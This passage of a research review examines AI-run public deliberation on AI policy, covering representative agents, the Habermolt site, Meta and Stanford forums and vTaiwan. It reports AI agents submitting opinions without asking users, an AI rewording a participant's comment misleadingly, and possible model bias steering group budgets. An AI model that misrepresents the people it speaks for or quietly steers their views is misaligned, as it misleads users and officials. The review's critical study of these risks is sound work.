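| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 |

These gains look small, but so does the benefit of having a representative at all. In the Gemini deliberations, the average similarity was 75.0 with the person's own group and 68.8 with other groups that discussed the same topic, so being represented added about 6.2 points. An agent could add a further gain of more than half that size by writing long messages instead of very short ones.

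Arguing from logic instead of emotion made no detectable difference in either set. The researchers varied the style of argument but not its quality, so this doesn't show that good arguments were useless. Exaggeration worked less well than honest numbers in the main experiment and no better in the Gemini one.

The experiment can't show what would happen if everyone used the tactics that worked. One person gains by making their agent long-winded and stubborn, but if all five do so, their advantages should mostly cancel out and the discussion should be longer and less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use at any point.

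The advantage of speaking late may come from the Policy Writer, which redrafts the budget right after the fifth agent speaks. It was also told to usually move at least one priority by ten points or more, unless the group clearly favoured the current draft, so it may well follow the last request it received. Rotating the speaking order would be an easy fix.

The choice of model is harder to make fair. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. The other three did not differ significantly. If panellists brought their own agents, those with better models might get more of what they wanted. Giving everyone the same model would remove that inequality but make the panel more vulnerable to any bias the model has.

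These results show which members gain influence over the budget, but not whether the AI pushes all groups in the same direction. The same Gemini model served as the Policy Writer throughout, so a bias in the model, for example towards innovation over restrictions, could have shifted every group's budget that way. Comparing each group's final budget with the average of its five members' preferred budgets would reveal such a pattern. The paper doesn't report this comparison and acknowledges that the budget task makes changes in collective outcomes hard to identify.

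### Speaking, being represented, or leaving it to one AI

The third experiment recruited real Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and 746 passed the attention check. Each took part in three processes in random order, with a different topic each time. In direct discussion, the person talked with four AI agents that played members of the public, and the Policy Writer drafted the budget. In the process with a representative, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a similar discussion. In the third process, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four interviews with simulated people and wrote the budget on its own.

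At the end, people rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers also collected ratings during and after each process, and a fairness score based on questions about influence, consistency, bias, accuracy and ethics. The next table shows how far direct discussion and the representative scored above the single AI, in standard deviations. The last column gives the representative's lead as a share of direct discussion's lead.

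| Measure | Direct discussion | Representative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 68 and 82 per cent figures. The other two satisfaction measures are less favourable to representatives, although people preferred representatives to the single AI on every measure. Representatives did not differ significantly from direct discussion.

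Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between being represented and speaking for themselves. Some seem to have missed having control. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents had a stronger preference for representation over direct discussion. If people like stubborn agents and stubborn agents gain more influence, users of a real system would have two reasons to choose them. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

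### How far people's own budgets moved

Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative, a significant difference (p = 0.004). The paper shows the change for the single AI only as a bar in a chart, but it states that direct discussion changed budgets most.

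These averages probably include careless answers as well as real changes of mind, and the study had no control group that only filled in the budget twice to help separate the two. If the researchers measured change the same way as similarity, someone who first enters 40, 30, 20 and 10 and later enters 30, 30, 25 and 15 has moved 10 points, perhaps without reconsidering anything.

The 1.5-point difference between direct discussion and representation is more informative, because careless answers should affect both about equally. It suggests that people change their views slightly more when they take part themselves. But the people in direct discussion were also not interviewed, and explaining a view to an interviewer may make people more attached to it.

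An average distance doesn't show direction either. Suppose one participant wants to give restrictions 50 per cent of the budget and another wants 20 per cent, and each then moves 15 points between restrictions and innovation. They could meet at 35 per cent, move apart to 65 and 5, or both shift upward to 65 and 35. The average change is 15 points in every case, but the gap between them closes in the first, doubles in the second and stays the same in the third. Neither the paper nor its appendices report which priorities gained or whether the spread of budgets fell.

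The direction in which people moved would be especially interesting for the economy topic, where one priority was higher taxes on AI companies. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and a Gemini model ran the discussions, which is a good reason to check for bias but doesn't imply any. They plan to release their data, which would also let others test whether people moved toward the budget their group had just adopted.

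No two humans deliberated together, which is the main limitation in applying the results to a panel. Participants in direct discussion talked with four agents that all ran on one model, and nobody had to persuade another person or heard how another person had reacted to the AI. The experiment shows that people's stated priorities for AI safety shift during AI-run processes, by an amount that depends somewhat on the process. Whether the priorities of people in a human group would become more alike remains untested.

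### Representatives that write from memory

The agents in these experiments interviewed people about the topic shortly before representing them, but a public service that handles many topics may skip that step. *Habermolt* describes a website of the same name where each agent keeps written notes about its user, decides which deliberations to join, and can submit an opinion without asking the user first. When the paper appeared in May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations.

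Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on a fresh interview, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions from agents outside the platform were about as similar, at 0.747, though those agents presumably ran on a wider range of models. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

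So AI representatives could make a group look as if it had converged when nobody's opinion had changed. A minister who read those 54 statements might see a broad consensus on technical safety that came partly from the way language models write. However, similar wording can express different positions. Also, only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and users who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views.

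Users can correct what an agent submits for them, and a weekly email points out the submission most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked the submissions. If a licensing panel used agents to represent its members, it would be safer to require each member to approve their agent's statement before the discussion than to rely on corrections afterwards.

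The agents also write and rank candidate group statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. *Habermolt* compared this method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two AI judges. The judges rated how usable the statements would be for policymakers on a five-point scale, where 2 means a general direction without specifics. The site's winning statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

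The paper concludes that statements become less representative as they become more specific, but this depends heavily on the judge. Two judges, one a model from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, compared each method's statements with those of a single model that was not told to be specific. The OpenAI judge found the specific version more representative in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the Anthropic judge did so in 87 per cent. For the site's own method, the figures were 62 and 93 per cent. Going by the Anthropic judge's verdicts, a panel could get a much more usable recommendation with a small loss of representativeness.

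### The Finnish experiment on AI in higher education

An experiment at the University of Turku in Finland fills the largest gap in this research because its participants deliberated with each other. In April 2026, 470 students met on Zoom in 86 small groups (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*). Each group had about two hours and a trained human facilitator, and had to agree on three recommendations for how the university should regulate AI in its courses.

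The experiment in Jäske, Kulha and colleagues' *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* varied two uses of AI independently, one for learning about the topic and one for combining members' viewpoints. This 2×2 design has four conditions: no AI, AI for learning only, AI for combining viewpoints only, and both. An AI agent built on the university's chatbot answered students' questions, and a language model helped draft recommendations. The University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study* reports that only some groups had support from AI agents.

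The researchers have not yet published the effects of either use. Jäske and colleagues list knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of deliberation among their outcomes, but their abstract gives no results. Kulha and colleagues say the findings on the language model will appear later. In Kulha and colleagues' report, students gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 to the statement that they'd had enough opportunity to express their opinion, and 8.4 to the statement that the drafting process was fair. The report combines all the groups, so these ratings can't show whether AI helped.

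Surveys before and after the discussions should let the researchers test whether opinions converged within groups. If they divided the 86 groups evenly, about 43 had each use of AI and 43 did not. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in a measure with one value per group, such as the spread of members' opinions, but the study could easily miss smaller effects.

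Comparing the 258 recommendations could also show whether different groups converged on similar policies. If AI-assisted groups recommended more similar policies than unassisted groups did, the AI may have steered them toward the same ideas, even if opinions within each group stayed diverse. Across all groups, the most common recommendations called for clear guidelines and training.

Agreement between groups could also have come from the human experts who answered questions, some of whom belonged to the university's AI working group. The University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* reports that when Kulha presented the recommendations to the university's management, Vice Rector Tapio Salakoski was pleased that they closely matched what the working group and faculties were already doing. The students may have reached the same sensible conclusions on their own, or,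 because the background materials were existing guidelines on AI in education, they may have learned the university's position during the process and recommended it back. If some groups got their answers only from the AI agent and others only from the experts, comparing their recommendations would help separate these explanations.

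## Real public deliberations on AI policy that used AI tools

Since 2023, technology companies, governments and volunteers have asked thousands of people how AI should behave and who should be responsible for the harm it causes, often using AI to run parts of the discussion. These events are more realistic than the experiments, and some of their results reach the people who write the rules. But the organisers mainly wanted to learn what the public thinks, so they did not set out to measure how the AI affected those opinions.

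### Stanford's platform manages turns

Several of the largest events took place on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-call system that needs no human moderator. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used it in October 2023 to consult the public about chatbots. The software controlled the speaking queue, nudged people who had not volunteered to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil. It took each group through the proposals and the arguments for and against them, then helped the group write questions for a panel of experts.

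A reporter from Democracy Technologies watched some of the rooms. A disembodied voice announced each topic, and speakers had up to 45 seconds per turn. Many did not realise they could end a turn early, so the rooms were often silent. Some people never spoke while the reporter was watching, despite repeated nudges.

According to these two accounts, the 2023 platform managed speaking turns and presented material that people had prepared, but supplied no arguments of its own. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, and human experts answered the questions. The software could still influence opinion by affecting who spoke and how a group worded its questions, but participants could not ask it what a rule would achieve. Because the platform was a basic AI facilitator, the forum is weak evidence about shared advisors.

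### How opinion moved in the 2023 forum

The forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, while a control group of 1,108 only took the surveys. Each country deliberated separately, in its own language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 small groups. The AI proposals in the later comparison with one-on-one chatbot conversations came from this poll. The table gives participants' average ratings of three proposals before and after the event, on a scale from 0 to 10.

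| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 | 7.60 → 7.84 | 7.32 → 8.15 | 6.98 → 7.50 |
| Users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is | 7.28 → 7.58 | 6.97 → 7.32 | 6.91 → 7.35 | 7.03 → 7.43 |

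Ratings of the second and third proposals started above the midpoint and rose further, as group polarization would predict, although not all of these increases were statistically significant. Opinion on the first proposal instead shifted from net support to net opposition in both the United States and Spain. In the United States, support fell from 43.7 to 34.0 per cent and opposition rose from 35.7 to 51.8 per cent.

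The four countries also moved in parallel. On the first proposal, the standard deviation of the four national averages was 0.41 before the event and 0.42 after it, even though every average fell by at least 0.7 points. The cause was probably something the countries shared, such as the proposals, the arguments for and against them, the software, or perhaps an ordinary dislike of secret data use. As with the Habermas Machine's groups, parallel movement alone does not show that an AI steered anyone.

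Opinions within the forum became slightly more alike, as the comparison with chatbot conversations showed. Chang and colleagues also report that the views of people who had used AI chatbots and people who had not generally moved closer together. Before the event, non-users tended to be more cautious.

Some of the movement came from people who previously had no opinion. In Germany, support for making informational chatbots predictable rose from 63.2 to 75.0 per cent. Opposition fell by only 0.7 points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 11.4 points. For people who start a discussion of frontier AI licences with no firm view, the first clear explanation, whether from a briefing book or a chatbot, could matter more than any later argument.

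### Later forums on AI agents and AI law

Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. It had 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033.

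*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, reports that participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers and that ask clarifying questions before producing anything. After deliberating, participants were less inclined to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely. In the 2023 forum, agreement with nearly the same statement rose by 10.6 points in Spain, 7.6 in Germany and 5.7 in the United States, and stayed level in Brazil. If the same software ran both forums, the different results are only a hint that it did not push this opinion in one fixed direction, because the countries and the topic also changed.

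Governments have used the platform too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes an event in March 2024 at which 447 citizens discussed how to use AI against deepfakes and false information. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was one of the organisers.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which Stanford ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted to know when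 they were dealing with an AI.

Neither summary gives ratings from before and after the discussion, so readers can't tell whether deliberation made people more open to risky uses or whether they already held that view. The Stanford summary calls the platform "AI-assisted" without explaining what the AI did. The software may have gained functions beyond managing turns since 2023.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes what is probably the event closest to AI safety policy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The agenda included the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and deploy these systems, which a licensing panel would also have to consider. However,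 the law doesn't cover generative AI, and the lab's summary doesn't mention any AI tool in the discussions.

The control groups for that event had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. At these sizes, the national comparison could usually detect an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations, and the Colorado comparison an effect of about 0.52. Both figures are somewhat too low, because people who talk in the same small group influence one another.

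The choice of questions may have steered the company forums more than the software did. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the 2023 topics together with Stanford. Participants could say how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, but none of the proposals covered independent testing before release. A licensing panel that let AI developers set its agenda would have the same problem, even if its software were neutral.

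### What the control groups cannot separate

The stated purpose of the control groups is to show that changes in opinion result from the deliberative event. They can do that reasonably well but, as in the metaverse poll, they cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion. For example, if participants' average rating of a proposal falls by 0.9 points and the control group's falls by 0.1, the event accounts for 0.8 points of the fall. The briefing could have caused all of that, or the AI could have caused 0.3 points of it that would not have occurred with a human moderator.

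To isolate the AI's effect, some groups would need a human moderator and the same materials. Even a forum the size of Meta's would give only a rough estimate of that effect. If half of the 1,545 participants had human moderators, and individual opinion changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers could usually detect a difference of about 0.43 points or more between the two kinds of moderation. That threshold is nearly half the largest US change in the table, and a turn manager's real effect could easily be smaller.

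Uneven participation further complicates the comparison. In 2023, 38.9 per cent of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 73.8 per cent of those assigned to the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds about them than people who fill in another questionnaire. The polling firm YouGov weighted the two samples by age, gender and education, but this would not remove that difference.

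### Summaries by ChatGPT in Taipei

vTaiwan, a volunteer group that organises public consultations on new laws in Taiwan, used AI on the content of the deliberation. On 20 December 2024, it held a workshop on AI regulation in Taipei with the body that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, to gather input for a planned law, the AI Basic Act. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how the workshop worked.

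Before the workshop, 104 people voted online on short statements using Polis, software that groups people by how they vote. Polis found five opinion groups. ChatGPT summarised how the groups differed, and the organisers turned this summary into a tree diagram. At the workshop, they used the diagram to explain why the discussion would focus on the five most divisive statements. The 44 participants were self-selected. They voted on each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), discussed it and voted again.

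The largest shift Yang and Bachmann describe was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes. The average rose from −0.17 to 0.69, equivalent to a move from about 4.6 to 6.7 on the licensing panel's 0-to-10 scale. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34, and 53.1 per cent of voters changed their answer. With 44 or fewer voters, only 17 out of 32 gives that percentage, so about a quarter of the people in the room probably did not vote both times.

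Opinions also converged. Their spread fell by 25 per cent on the disclosure statement and by 5 per cent on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. These figures treat the paper's "Polarisation Index" as the standard deviation after the discussion divided by the one before. The paper also defines the index as the standard deviation divided by the width of the scale, but that ratio can never exceed 0.5 and the index was 0.75 for disclosure, so the first definition must be the right one. A second index in the paper implies a fall of roughly 11 per cent on whether developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content.

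We can't tell from the workshop whether ChatGPT contributed to the convergence on accountability, the statement closest to AI safety policy. No group discussed the same statements without the summaries, and no control group voted twice without a discussion. The organisers also displayed the votes live, which Yang and Bachmann acknowledge may have drawn people toward the prevailing opinion.

If the summaries did steer the workshop, they probably did so by influencing how people understood the disagreement. Describing one group as "worried about safety" and another as "worried about innovation" shapes what participants think the argument is about before it starts. It may also leave out a group that fits neither description, whose members support licences for big companies because they distrust those companies. As a partial safeguard, vTaiwan participants vote on whether AI summaries accurately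 represent the different camps, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

People Powered also gives an example of AI changing what people said. At another event, on a fraud law, the organisers used AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' comments. The AI replaced a Mandarin word for "driver", which has several meanings in this context, with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local readers. The organisers had found that AI tools were less reliable in Traditional Chinese. In an AI policy discussion, replacing "approval" with "licence" could do more damage, because readers might not notice the change.

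vTaiwan presented the workshop's findings to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025, and its coordinator says the commission's recommendations on the draft law reflected some of them. Taiwan's legislature adopted the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is unclear whether the workshop influenced the final text, and even less clear whether ChatGPT's description of the workshop did.

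Earlier projects gave language models similar or larger roles. Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran an OpenAI-funded pilot in which about a thousand people set priorities for AI governance and language models helped map where they agreed. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a process in which GPT-4 turned points of consensus into policy clauses. Experts and the public refined the draft before a final vote. Reviewers could catch a badly worded clause this way, but they are less likely to notice if the model left one out.

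### Conversations with an AI in Washington, D.C.

In 2025, Washington, DC's city government let residents converse with AI. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes Deliberation.io, a platform from Stanford and MIT. Users first consider a topic alone, then an AI questions them in a Socratic style. The platform also shows how other users' opinions are distributed and generates follow-up questions. In some versions, the AI also writes a consensus statement. The platform therefore combines a personal assistant, a facilitator and a mediator in one AI system that everyone talks to.

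The city used it from March 2025 for discussions of AI in education, and in July at a public session on how government should use AI. José Ramón Enríquez leads the project. In his experiments, Socratic questions made people with extreme views more moderate. The Stanford Daily doesn't report participants' opinions before and after the Washington discussions, so it is unknown whether the same happened there. One of the developers told the newspaper that AI-written consensus statements and follow-up questions seemed to help large groups produce better results, which could happen without opinions changing.

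City officials said the main conclusion of the July session was that people want AI to help them deal with the government. This may well be true, but people who come to a session about AI and agree to discuss it with an AI probably like the technology more than other residents do.

### Who agrees to take part

An experiment in Germany supports this suspicion. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising content, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the process to be.

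People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. This "AI penalty" was larger among people who considered AI risky and smaller among those who saw benefits for society or tended to attribute human qualities to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain in an earlier version of the paper that the risk questions covered existential threats as well as the economy, election campaigns and international security. The people most worried about AI risks are therefore the most likely to stay away from an AI-run panel on AI safety.

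Here is an invented example of how that could affect a licensing panel. Half the population is wary of AI and rates licences at 8 on average, while the other half rates them at 5. If humans run the panel and 10 per cent of each half accept an invitation, the panel's average starts at 6.5. If an AI runs it and 6 per cent of the wary half and 9 per cent of the other half accept, the wary members make up 40 per cent of the panel instead of 50, and the average starts at 6.2.

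The panel has already become less favourable to licences before the discussion starts. It may become even less favourable during the discussion, because fewer members know the arguments for licences. Surveys of the panel before and after the discussion would not show the initial shift, since the missing people are in neither survey.

Ordinary quotas would not reliably fix this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide over AI does not follow the usual gaps in education and social background, so a panel can match the population on age, gender and schooling and still have too few people who fear AI. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit, and invite more wary people. Researchers who compare AI-run with human-run panels could recruit everyone on the same terms before assigning them to one or the other.

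The experiment measured stated interest in a hypothetical event, and real decisions to take part may depend more on pay or free time. Each person also saw both AI and human versions, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Attitudes may have changed since the February 2025 survey. The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size on a real panel is uncertain.

### Signs of shared advisors outside organised events

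People can also consult an AI that the organisers did not provide, and the Meta forums offer slight evidence of this. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 62.0 to 74.3 per cent in Brazil, from 61.7 to 69.0 in Germany, from 64.2 to 73.6 in Spain and from 59.5 to 71.3 in the United States. CDDRL reports that AI use in Turkey rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent in 2024.

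Trying a chatbot is a natural way to prepare for a discussion about chatbots. But if some participants asked ChatGPT about the proposals, the forum had a shared advisor that its organisers had not vetted, in addition to the vetted briefing materials. The majority who already used chatbots could also have asked about the proposals without affecting these figures. The figures don't show what anyone asked or whether the answers changed their ratings.

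Qiu and colleagues looked for a much broader effect in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They proposed a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and later learn from what those users write, which narrows the range of ideas. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the new versions may also have attracted different users or different uses. The users also weren't making a decision as a group, so the data can't show whether members of one panel grew more alike.

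Officials can end up sharing an AI advisor without using a chatbot if they all read the same AI-written account of public opinion. vTaiwan's volunteers use AI to help write their final reports, and a commission or ministry that receives one may have no other record of what people said. A slanted sentence in such a report could expose every official who reads it to the same slant, and they may give it more weight than a chatbot's own opinion because it appears to come from citizens.

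None of the public deliberations described here compared a policy body whose members all used the same AI advisor with a similar body whose members did not. They also do not show which AI systems were consulted by the legislators and officials who received the results. Organisers of future events could at least add one question to the final survey, asking participants whether they had discussed the proposals with a chatbot and, if so, which one.
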